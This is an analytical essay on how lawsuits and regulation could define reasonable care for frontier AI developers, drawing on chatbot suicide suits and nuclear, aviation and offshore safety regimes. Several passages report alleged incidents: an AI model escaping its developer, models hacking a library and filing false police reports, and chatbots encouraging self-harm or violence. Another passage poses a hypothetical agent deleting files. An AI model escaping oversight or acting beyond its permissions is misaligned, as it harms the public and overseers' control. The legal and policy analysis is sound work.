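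The judge ruled at a stage when courts assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true and ask only whether the law would then allow the claim. So the judge held that a chatbot's maker could be liable for such a death, not that this one had been careless, and the ruling does not bind other courts. The parties reportedly settled in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so an appeals court will probably never review it. Hurwitz and Lu (2026) warn in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* that such early settlements may slow the growth of precedent, even if they push companies to change what they do. Other companies could learn from the FTC's data security settlements because the agency published the failures it had found, but they can learn much less from a confidential settlement.

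The largest group of suits is against OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, sued the company that August for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They allege that OpenAI had technology to block users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). If a court found this negligent, every chatbot company would learn of one precaution it had to take.

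In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve such cases, including the Raines', according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December 1 there were 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco. In the main legal dispute, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would rule out strict product liability and leave the families to prove negligence.

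A few suits concern victims who had not been talking to the chatbot. One concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to Stein-Erik Soelberg's killing of his mother. A separate federal suit concerns his own suicide, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that a judge refused to pause it in April 2026. In another suit, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. The suits over the killing and the shooting come closest to a terrorist's misuse of a model, because a user chose to do the harm and the victim had no relationship with the company.

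| Question | Position in December 2026 | Why a catastrophe would reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the developer owe the victim a duty? | A Florida judge let a user's family sue; OpenAI denies that it had a duty to warn about the Florida gunman | Most victims would have no connection with the developer or the user |
| Is the model a product or a service? | The same Florida judge let a product claim proceed; the parties dispute the point in California | A stolen model, or one used only inside the company, may never have been sold |
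| Did the model cause the harm? | Undecided, and likely to depend on the facts of each case | Investigators might be unable to trace an attack to a model |
| Was the developer careless? | Undecided in the coordinated suits | The relevant precautions would be different |

The gaps vary with the type of catastrophe. After a biological attack, causation might be the hardest thing to prove, since the attacker could have used several models as well as textbooks. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* expects negligence claims over ordinary violence to turn on causation too, but there a family can often produce the whole conversation. A cyberattack usually leaves better records. If a model escapes from its developer and does harm without any user's help, causation may be fairly simple, but plaintiffs would struggle to show what the developer should have done, because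 researchers do not know how to control such models reliably. (Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine would help plaintiffs past this difficulty without resolving it.)

State officials have also started to sue. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight attorneys general filed coordinated complaints in October, many with claims similar to those Meta had recently settled. A public official has less reason than a grieving family to accept a secret settlement. But claims modeled on social media cases are unlikely to produce a ruling on biological testing.

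### What a developer can foresee

Negligence law generally makes people pay only for the kinds of harm they could reasonably have foreseen. A developer might therefore argue that nobody foresaw what its model did, since even the people who train a new model cannot predict all its abilities.

Whether that argument works depends on how precisely the court describes the harm. Perhaps nobody could have foreseen that a model would reveal a nerve agent recipe when a user phrased the request as a poem, but plenty of people had foreseen that a model might help somebody make one. Courts usually require a defendant to have foreseen only the general kind of harm, not the exact way it came about, which favors the victims.

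The developers' own warnings also help show that catastrophic harm was foreseeable. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by four nonprofits against the leading developers, collects many of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%, and a Google DeepMind paper discussed harms that could "permanently destroy humanity." A company whose safety framework covers biological weapons will struggle to convince a jury that it had not considered that risk.

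OpenAI makes a different defense in the Florida State University case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This defense concerns one user's intentions rather than what a new model might do. Courts often excuse a defendant when someone else deliberately commits a crime, but not when the danger of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The Florida Supreme Court's anthrax decision is an example, because the main reason to lock anthrax away is to keep a murderer from stealing it. Similarly, a developer that released a model after tests showed it could help novices make a pathogen could hardly claim that the first bioterrorist's use of it was unforeseeable. It would have a better defense if its model had told a future gunman when a building was busy.

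Near misses make later harms easier to foresee, even if nobody sues over them. The nonprofits allege that after an OpenAI model's escape in July 2026, several developers investigated dozens and eventually thousands of similar events. The alleged incidents include an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. After that, no frontier developer could plausibly say it had never considered that a model might escape.

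Even when a developer should have foreseen a danger, a plaintiff must usually identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that under current law, not building the model does not count as such a precaution. Victims of catastrophic harms will therefore probably find it easier to show that the developer should have foreseen the danger than to show what it should have done about it.

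### Technical standards as evidence

Technical standards might fill that gap, as they do in engineering cases. To study how courts have used them, Hurwitz and Lu searched the legal database Westlaw for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability", reviewed the results, and kept 107 cases that discussed standards in substance. They defined standards broadly, including regulations, trade custom and companies' internal policies as well as the specifications of engineering bodies.

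Research has found that compliance with a technical standard almost never settles a case and that non-compliance is rarely enough by itself; judges and juries treat both as evidence. Judge Hand took a similar view of industry custom in the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932. He held that tugs without working radios were unfit for their voyage, although most tug owners did not supply radios, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

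Legislatures can give compliance more legal weight. Until a repeal took effect in early 2024, Michigan protected drug makers, with some exceptions, from liability for drugs that federal regulators had approved. Texas law presumes that a carmaker is not liable if it met the relevant federal safety standard, but lets the injured person show that the standard was inadequate. Federal rules sometimes displace state injury law altogether. Pennsylvania, by contrast, does not let manufacturers in design-defect cases tell the jury that they complied.

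The survey covers only reported decisions, so it leaves out cases that settled, and Hurwitz and Lu acknowledge that their sample is too limited for statistical analysis. They also used ChatGPT to look for patterns and draft the main findings, which they then revised. One footnote cites *Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.*, which seems to be a mixture of two real cases cited elsewhere in the article. The details of individual cases therefore need checking, but the main finding agrees with what legal textbooks have taught for decades.

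A company can be held liable even if its product met a safety standard, which complicates Dean Ball's comparison of AI models with car brakes. A court can ask whether the brakes met the federal standard, but the carmaker may lose even if they did. Similarly, if NIST published a test for biological misuse, a developer that passed it would have good evidence of care, but a jury could still find it negligent.

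Because models change so quickly, when a safety standard was published will matter more for AI than it did for brakes, and lawyers will argue about it in almost every AI case. A Mississippi court held that an electrical standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry knew in 1974. Another court let a plaintiff use a later technical standard to show that a safer design had been possible. Similarly, a safety test published in 2027 would be weak evidence of what a developer should have known in 2026, but it might show that the developer could have run such a test.

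### The suit to halt frontier development

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

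The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The law suits their purpose because it allows a court to order a company to stop before a catastrophe happens. In this respect the suit resembles a license application more than a damages claim, except that outsiders started it and a judge without technical staff would decide it.

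Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and developing superintelligence. Congress has not passed the ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar proposed, so the plaintiffs must show that these practices break some other law or are unfair. Laws against hacking might apply to the incidents in which models broke into other people's systems, but a judge could punish a break-in without stopping the development of every new model.

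The plaintiffs may not get that far. Since 2004, private parties have been able to sue under this law only if they lost money or property because of the practice. The California Supreme Court made this easier for campaign groups in 2023, when it held that an organization can qualify by diverting staff time to fight the practice, as long as it does so for reasons other than the lawsuit. The nonprofits will probably rely on that decision. California judges can also decline to decide an unfair-competition case that would require them to set complex economic policy. Whether the world's largest AI companies should stop developing new models is a very complex question of economic policy, and the companies will no doubt argue that Congress should decide it.

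By November 13 no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled. If the judge dismisses the case because the nonprofits have lost no money, developers will learn nothing about reasonable care. They would learn little more from a total freeze, which would not specify what would make it safe to start again. A narrower order might be more useful, such as one forbidding OpenAI to test hacking agents on any computer connected to the internet. Other developers could copy that precaution, and the order would avoid the vagueness that led an appeals court to throw out the FTC's order against LabMD.

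### Charging for near misses

Weil (2024) proposes that courts use small accidents to charge developers for the risk of the worst disasters before they happen, since no developer could pay for them afterward. If a model caused modest harm in a way that revealed a much larger danger, the developer would pay for the harm plus punitive damages based on the danger. Weil would also apply strict liability, so that victims did not have to prove carelessness.

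Suppose each release of a certain kind of model has a 1% chance of an accident that does $50 million in harm, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion. The expected harm per release is $500,000 from the accident and $100 million from the disaster. If the developer could never pay for the disaster, the court has to collect that $100 million through punitive damages for accidents. Since only 1% of releases cause an accident, the punitive damages for each accident must be $10 billion.

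A developer facing such an award would have a strong reason to prevent accidents, but not necessarily disasters. Suppose it can spend $30 million on better containment, which halves the chance of both, or $1 million on a filter that stops its agents from contacting outside websites during tests. The filter also halves the chance of the accident, but it doesn't reduce the chance of the disaster, because a model that made a serious attempt to escape would find another way out.

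| Precaution | Cost ($ million) | Expected damages for the accident ($ million) | Total ($ million) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100.5 | 100.5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Containment | 30 | 50.3 | 80.3 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Filter | 1 | 50.3 | 51.3 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Both | 31 | 25.1 | 56.1 | 1 in 20,000 |

The developer buys only the filter. Society would have gained $50 million from the containment, which is more than it costs, but once the filter is in place the containment saves the developer only about $25 million. The public then sees fewer accidents and gets fewer warnings, but is in just as much danger as before.

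A reader raised a similar worry in a comment on Weil's article, and Weil agreed that it was a real problem. He would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. The developer would then gain little by installing the filter. But if it installed neither precaution, it could argue that a cheap filter would have prevented the accident, and so owe little in punitive damages. It would have no reason to buy the containment either. A court could try to solve this by doubling the award against a developer that had installed only the filter, but it would have to know that the filter had left the risk of disaster unchanged, which is very hard to establish for a disaster that has never happened.

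The size of the award depends just as heavily on guesswork. If one expert put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in a million, the right punitive damages would be $10 billion by the first estimate and $100 million by the second. Such an award may also be unconstitutional. In 2003 the U.S. Supreme Court held that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation will rarely be lawful, and the award in the example is 200 times the compensation. Weil acknowledges that courts have never based punitive damages on harm that did not happen, and thinks legislation is the likelier route. Legislators could also announce the new liability before the first accident, while a court has to wait for a case.

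The proposal depends on developers expecting some small accidents before a large one, and Weil accepts that it would not deter them much if they expected none. He therefore suggests requiring developers to buy insurance, with coverage that increases with their models' dangerous capabilities, so that they would have to convince a cautious insurer before a release. But according to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that a catastrophe might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. Requiring insurance against every possible loss could therefore amount to a ban, while capping the required coverage would leave out the worst losses.

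Even if the proposal worked perfectly, it would produce little precedent about care, because a court applying strict liability does not have to say what the developer should have done. The developer learns what an accident costs but must work out for itself how to avoid one. A company that understands its models can do that, but the ruling gives little help to one that doesn't.

### Law made after a disaster

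If none of these suits clarifies the standard in time, the first real precedent may come from litigation over the catastrophe itself, and it might not be a good one.

In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) tested how knowing about a disaster affects judgments of care. They asked one group of people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding at a drawbridge, and 24% thought it should. A second group read parallel evidence as jurors in a trial, after the city had decided against the precaution and a flood had occurred. Of these jurors, 57% found the city negligent. A third group, also acting as jurors, was warned about hindsight, but 56% still found negligence. Most of the first group would therefore have made a decision that most of the jurors found negligent.

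The participants were judging a hypothetical flood and did not deliberate as a real jury would, so the exact percentages are only a rough guide. The effect could well be stronger after a real disaster that killed thousands of people. A jury might then condemn almost any release decision, and other developers could not tell which of the defendant's choices had been wrong. Craswell and Calfee showed that such uncertainty can make companies too cautious or not cautious enough.

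The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (2006) described another problem in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?* Judges who make law while deciding a dispute tend to assume, often wrongly, that it is typical of the disputes the law will later cover. If the first AI catastrophe came from a model whose weights anyone could download, a court might impose a duty that made sense for published weights but little sense for a model on a company's own servers. In most areas of law, later cases would correct the mistake, but there might be no second AI catastrophe for decades, and so no case in which to correct it. Legislators who write laws right after a disaster are prone to the same error, but they can call witnesses about other kinds of accident.

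A disaster often produces no ruling on whether the company took reasonable care. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system repeatedly pushed their noses down. Boeing settled most of the families' suits. In 2021 it accepted responsibility for compensating the families of those who died in the second crash, and they gave up their claim to punitive damages. So when a case over that crash finally reached a jury verdict in November 2025, the jurors decided only how much Boeing should pay. The families' suits barely addressed how a careful company would design such a system. An AI developer with enough money would have the same reasons to settle.

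The Deepwater Horizon litigation went better. In April 2010 an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. Judge Carl Barbier heard the case without a jury and published a ruling of about 150 pages in September 2014. He found that BP had been grossly negligent and divided the blame between BP (67%), the rig's owner Transocean (30%) and the cement contractor Halliburton (3%). He paid particular attention to a mistake that any drilling company could learn from. A pressure test should have shown the crew that the cement had not sealed the well, but they accepted an implausible explanation for the result and carried on.

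The difference probably arose mainly because the federal government was suing for fines under the Clean Water Act, and a finding of gross negligence raised the maximum from $1,100 to $4,300 per barrel spilled. Billions of dollars therefore depended on exactly how careless BP had been. A judge, unlike a jury, also has to give reasons, and could separate serious failures from minor ones with less risk of condemning everything in hindsight. A statute that set fines for AI disasters according to the developer's fault might produce similarly useful rulings.

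But Barbier could draw on years of experience with pressure tests on oil wells, and engineers largely agreed about what this one meant. A judge in the first case about an AI-assisted epidemic would hear from experts who disagreed about what tests of the model measured. Barbier's ruling also took more than four years, longer than most frontier models stay in use.

### What carries over from small harms

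Precedents from small harms are most useful where the same precaution prevents both small and large ones. The nonprofits allege that OpenAI took days to discover July's escape. If a court held that a developer must watch its agents closely enough to notice an escape within an hour, the ruling would apply just as well to an agent attacking a power grid. Suits over stolen customer data can clarify how a company should control access to its most valuable files, including its model weights. The chatbot cases may establish that a developer must investigate warnings, keep its own safety promises and use a safeguard it already has.

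Lawsuits over small harms are unlikely to establish how to test whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, or what test result should stop a release. A model either gives someone significant help with a weapon or it doesn't, and there are few minor biological attacks from which a court could learn where the line is. A small case also can't settle how long a developer should delay a release because of a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disaster.

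A small case could even set the wrong level of care. Suppose a developer reviews a model for 24 hours before its staff start to use it, and the model then deletes a customer's files, causing a $1 million loss. A longer review would have cost $5 million, so the court finds that the developer took reasonable care. That finding is correct under the Hand formula because the loss was small. But the next developer's lawyers will cite the case as authority that 24 hours is enough, even if their client's model could shut down a hospital network.

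## How nuclear, aviation and offshore regulators gave standards meaning

Nuclear plants, airliners and oil platforms can also kill many people in a single accident. Their regulators started with standards about as open-ended as "reasonable care" and defined what counted as a safe design without waiting for lawsuits, often by deciding whether to approve a particular plant or aircraft. All three industries still had serious accidents, usually when a regulator already had the power to act and used it badly.

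### Nuclear power

Since 1954, American law has allowed a company to operate a nuclear plant only if the regulator finds that the plant will provide "adequate protection to the health and safety of the public." Neither Congress nor the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has defined the phrase. In its response to comments on a new licensing framework, the NRC (2026) explained that a plant that complies with NRC regulations may be presumed to provide adequate protection, but that no single requirement determines whether a plant is safe enough.

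Much of the phrase's meaning therefore came from decisions about individual plants. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, let a company start building a fast breeder reactor, a type with little operating history, about 35 miles from Detroit. The AEC's safety advisers had warned that nobody knew enough to be confident that the reactor would be safe there. Labor unions sued and lost at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961). The Court allowed the AEC to put off its final safety finding until the company applied to operate the reactor.

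The reactor got its license. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. Deciding in two stages gave the AEC time to learn about a new design, but it also left the harder decision until after the company had spent its money, when refusal would have been most painful.

The AEC also turned vague words into numbers for the whole industry. In 1971 it required reactors to have "abundant" emergency cooling in case a pipe broke and the normal coolant escaped. Small-scale tests in Idaho around that time suggested that the emergency water might not reach the fuel. Because of those tests, the AEC quickly made "abundant" more specific, without waiting for an accident. Its interim criteria limited the temperature of the fuel's metal casing to 2,300°F. The campaigner Ralph Nader thought the criteria inadequate and asked the agency to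 shut down twenty plants or reduce their power. It refused, and an appeals court upheld the refusal in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). By then the agency had held long hearings and lowered the limit to 2,200°F.

The NRC did not set numbers for the overall risk until 1986, 32 years after Congress wrote "adequate protection" into law. It announced that a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbors' risk of dying suddenly in an accident, and no more than 0.1% to the local risk of dying of cancer. About 1 American in 2,000 died in an accident each year and about 1 in 500 died of cancer, so the goals worked out to added annual risks of 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000. Nobody can observe risks that small, so engineers instead calculate the probability of severe damage to the reactor core, for which the usual target is below 1 in 10,000 per reactor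 per year. The goals were a nonbinding policy statement, but they influenced later decisions, including when to demand improvements at existing plants.

The worst accident at an American nuclear power plant happened before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted its safety goals. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The regulations had concentrated on large pipe breaks, not small leaks. The same kind of valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and operators made a similar mistake, but that reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. Neither the manufacturer nor the NRC made sure that other operators learned from it. President Carter's commission on the accident concluded that the industry and the NRC had come to treat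 compliance with regulations as if it were safety.

### Federal limits in court

More than 2,000 people sued over illnesses they blamed on radiation from Three Mile Island. Sixteen years after the accident, the Third Circuit's *In Re TMI* (1995) decided what standard of care the plant's operators had owed them.

Federal regulations generally limited the public's radiation exposure from a plant to 0.5 rem a year, and also limited the concentration of radioactive material at the plant's boundary. They also directed operators to keep exposures "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The victims wanted ALARA to be part of the duty of care. The court refused because ALARA would in effect have been a negligence standard. Juries would have decided "case by case and plant by plant" how safe a nuclear plant had to be, and even an operator that acted in good faith could not have known whether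 it had done enough.

The operators' only duty was to stay within the numerical limits. They admitted that concentrations at the boundary had exceeded the limit, so they had breached that duty, whether or not anyone had been standing there. But an operator that stayed within the limits would not have been liable, even if it could have cut its releases further at little cost. Under ordinary negligence law, following regulations is seldom a complete defense. Fixed limits protected operators from a jury's hindsight but left the public to bear the harm if the limits were too lenient.

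A court could not simply do the same for AI developers. Congress had put nuclear safety under exclusive federal control, so federal law displaced Pennsylvania's ordinary duty of care. An appeals court in another nuclear case had already called the NRC's regulations the "sole measure" of the duty, according to an NRC (1994) litigation report. Congress had also limited the industry's liability in 1957, after companies said they would otherwise have to withdraw. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that such a cap does not limit the harm itself. Even with clear radiation limits, the plaintiffs received no money because they could not prove that the radiation had made them ill.

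The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) continued to enforce the duty to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In 1975 it published numerical guides for light-water reactors, the standard American type, and an operator that met them had conclusively satisfied ALARA. Companies with other types of reactor had no such guides.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to abolish ALARA, rely on the dose limits, and require stricter precautions as doses approach them. According to Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026), the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, complained that designers of new reactors were "trying to hit a moving target" because people disagree about what is reasonable. He expected little change at existing plants, which have worked with ALARA for decades. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, reported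 that the limits themselves would not change, and asked whether doses might creep closer to them.

Experience had made the standard clear to established operators but much less clear to newcomers, and every AI developer is a newcomer in this sense. The NRC could consider dropping the open duty because its numerical limits would remain, and no AI regulator has equivalent limits.

### The new framework for reactors

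The NRC moved in the opposite direction on reactor design. Its older licensing regulations assumed a light-water reactor, so a company with a different design had to ask for exemptions from requirements that made no sense for it. Part 53, a new optional framework, took effect on April 29, 2026. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) reports that it omits, among other things, the general design criteria that once required "abundant" cooling. Applicants instead analyze how their own design could fail and show that their safeguards are good enough. They may choose among generally accepted technical standards for inspecting and testing equipment.

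Some requirements remain fixed. For a defined set of accidents, applicants must show by calculation that a person at the edge of the site would receive no more than 25 rem in two hours. The NRC describes this figure as a tool for choosing safeguards, not as an acceptable dose. For other kinds of accident, applicants cannot rely on one safeguard alone. They must also assess the plant's overall risk, but they can propose their own metric and target, and the 1986 goals are one acceptable choice.

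Commenters objected to this freedom over both cost and safety. One wrote that the lack of definite acceptance criteria would expose applicants to unnecessary costs. Another found the requirement for a risk measure subjective and feared it would make it harder to ensure that new reactors were as safe as existing ones. The NRC kept the requirement and promised more guidance, which applicants do not have to follow.

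An open standard is less dangerous in nuclear licensing than in negligence law, because if an applicant chooses a poor measure of risk, the regulator sends the application back before anyone is hurt. On November 9, 2026, the NRC approved construction of four gas-cooled reactors in Texas after an 18-month review that used Part 53's central method. It was the agency's first approval of a pebble-bed core, which uses balls of fuel instead of rods, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026). The company still needs a separate license to operate the plant.

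Licensing can also produce few precedents if few projects get through it. Only two reactors approved under the process that the NRC introduced in 1989 have started commercial operation, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule* (2026), though construction costs and cheap natural gas were also major causes.

### Aviation and the one-in-a-billion failure

The American regulation on aircraft systems (14 CFR 25.1309) requires a failure that would be catastrophic to be "extremely improbable". The regulation gives no number. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supplies one, and sets less demanding targets for less serious failures:

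| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major: noticeably more work for the crew, perhaps some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Aviation regulators derived their limit for each catastrophic failure, one in a billion per flight hour, from the accident record and one guess. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so all system failures together could cause at most one such accident in 10 million flight hours. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the total equally among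 them.

No manufacturer can use test flights to prove that a failure will happen less than once in a billion hours, which is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead measure how often components fail and combine the results. If a component fails once in 100,000 hours and an independent backup is equally reliable, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. The calculation is badly wrong if the same fault can disable both.

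Failure rates also do not work for software, which does not wear out like a pump. Aviation regulators instead accept compliance with DO-178C, a technical standard that requires more thorough checks for software whose failure would do more harm. Kierans and colleagues recommend its documentation and outside validation as a model for AI. But DO-178C depends on tracing each piece of code to a written requirement. Nobody can do that with the billions of learned numbers in a frontier model, so the standard's documentation would carry over to AI better than the assurance it provides.

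### Special conditions

Aviation law lets the FAA add requirements for new designs that lawmakers did not foresee, which addresses a concern raised by critics of fixed rules. If an aircraft has a "novel or unusual" feature that the existing regulations do not adequately cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The conditions must provide the same level of safety as the ordinary regulations, and the manufacturer must meet them before the FAA certifies the design.

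Boeing's 787 used large lithium-ion batteries, which can catch fire in ways that older aircraft batteries did not. The FAA identified this danger before the 787 had flown. It proposed special conditions in April 2007 and adopted them that October, four years before the aircraft entered service. One condition required a design that prevented uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure.

In January 2013, two 787 batteries overheated within ten days. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000. The FAA grounded every American 787, and Boeing put the batteries in steel boxes that vented outside the aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not designed for the worst effects of a short circuit inside a cell, and that the FAA had not noticed. Special conditions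 let a regulator set requirements for new technology, but someone still has to judge, with less experience to draw on, whether the manufacturer has met them.

The grounding worked well, however. Nobody died, the FAA could stop every aircraft within hours, and engineers learned from the failure what to fix. A regulator could stop an AI model almost as quickly, unless people had already downloaded it.

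### The 737 MAX

Special conditions also depend on someone telling the regulator that a feature is new. Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 MAX to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitched too steeply into the oncoming air. At a 2013 meeting, Boeing staff warned that describing MCAS as a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training, and proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, according to minutes later published by a House committee. An international panel that reviewed the certification in 2019 found that MCAS used the tail in a way the regulations had not anticipated. The panel thought the FAA would probably have demanded a special review if the agency's technical staff had known the details.

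Boeing never applied the one-in-a-billion target to MCAS going wrong in normal flight, so the target did not prevent the crashes. Boeing classified that failure as "major" because it assumed pilots would recognize and correct the problem within seconds. Major failures are allowed to happen once in 100,000 flight hours, so the design could rely on a single sensor. But in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic. The safety board found that Boeing's later tests had left out the other cockpit alarms a faulty sensor would set off.

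In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the tail surface about four times as far each time it activated. Key FAA staff did not learn of the change. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. It also certified the aircraft as a new version of one it had first approved in 1967, which meant that many features did not need a new review.

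After the first crash, in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It issued a warning to pilots and let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash came less than five months later. (The families' lawsuits, mostly settled, did little to establish how Boeing should have designed the system.)

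A frontier AI law could fail in the same way. Suppose it required the strictest tests only for models that could cause a catastrophe, and let each developer decide which models those were. A developer that assumed users would notice and stop a misbehaving agent could put a dangerous model in a lower-risk category, and the strictest tests would never apply. A regulator would need to check the assumptions behind the classification, and again whenever the developer gave the model new tools or permissions.

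### Offshore oil and the safety case

On July 6, 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded, neighboring platforms kept pumping oil toward the fire, and 167 people died. Britain had detailed regulations on offshore construction and fire-fighting equipment. A government inspector had visited the platform weeks earlier and missed the poor handover of information between shifts. Lord Cullen's public inquiry (1990) called the inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use" for judging how well the company managed safety.

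Cullen recommended replacing many of the detailed rules with goals. Since the 1990s, a company has had to submit a safety case for each offshore installation, identifying what could cause a major accident and showing how it controls the risk. The company cannot operate the installation until the regulator accepts the case, and it must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Schuett and colleagues had offshore safety cases in mind as one model for AI.

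ALARP resembles the Hand formula but is stricter. In a 1949 case about a miner's death, an English court held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Suppose a blast wall costs £3 million and prevents £2 million of expected harm. The Hand formula would let the company leave it out, but ALARP would probably require it, because £3 million is not grossly disproportionate to £2 million. British guidance has included ratios of cost to prevented harm from about 2 to 10, with higher ratios for greater dangers.

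Experts may disagree a thousandfold about the probability of an AI catastrophe, so even a ratio of 10 would settle few arguments. The burden of proof matters more. If the British regulator prosecutes a company, the company has to prove that a further precaution was not reasonably practicable, whereas an American plaintiff has to prove that the defendant should have taken the precaution. An AI developer that had to prove further precautions were not reasonably practicable could not benefit from a lack of evidence.

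Every British offshore installation needs a refuge where workers can shelter from fire and smoke. The regulator's guidance also set the maximum acceptable chance of losing that refuge in an accident at 1 in 1,000 a year.

Safety cases can turn into paperwork. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its operators had recently obtained a safety case for it. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found the safety case full of errors, and blamed a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. The people who wrote the case set out to document that the aircraft was safe instead of looking for hazards. An AI developer whose earlier models have done no harm might easily do the same.

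The United States kept a more prescriptive system in the Gulf of Mexico, where inspectors worked through checklists. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster (2011) found that the regulations had not kept up as companies drilled in deeper water. The regulations did not require the pressure test that the rig's crew misread, or explain how to conduct it. The commission recommended adding something like the North Sea's safety cases. It noted that offshore workers in American waters had died at more than four times the European rate between 2004 and 2009, although many of the same companies worked in both places. This difference is useful evidence about ordinary accidents, such as falls and helicopter crashes, but it may not hold for rare explosions.

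The commission blamed the American agency's lack of expertise and its role in collecting billions of dollars in oil revenue, as well as the prescriptive rules. The agency had approved BP's plan for a spill in the Gulf even though it listed walruses, which do not live there, among the local wildlife. An agency that missed such an error would have had trouble evaluating a safety case. After the disaster, the government required both specific pressure tests and general safety management programs.

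In all three industries, regulators also had to promote the industry they regulated. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 for this reason, and removed the Federal Aviation Administration's duty to promote aviation in 1996, after a fatal crash. Britain moved offshore safety out of its energy department after Piper Alpha, and the United States broke up its offshore agency after Deepwater Horizon. An AI regulator could be separate from the officials who promote the industry from the start.

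### Why regulators cannot just measure the results

One could avoid much of this trouble by telling companies not to cause disasters and punishing those that do. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, considered that option in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018). The study found the usual contrast between "prescriptive" and "performance-based" regulation too crude. It asked whether a regulation dictates an action or a result, and whether it deals with one part of the danger or all of it. The examples here are mostly from the industries above:

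| | Requires an action | Requires a result |
|---|---|---|
| One part of the danger | Carry out a pressure test before removing the heavy drilling fluid | Keep the fuel's casing below 2,200°F |
| The whole danger | Write a safety case and follow it | Do not cause a disaster |

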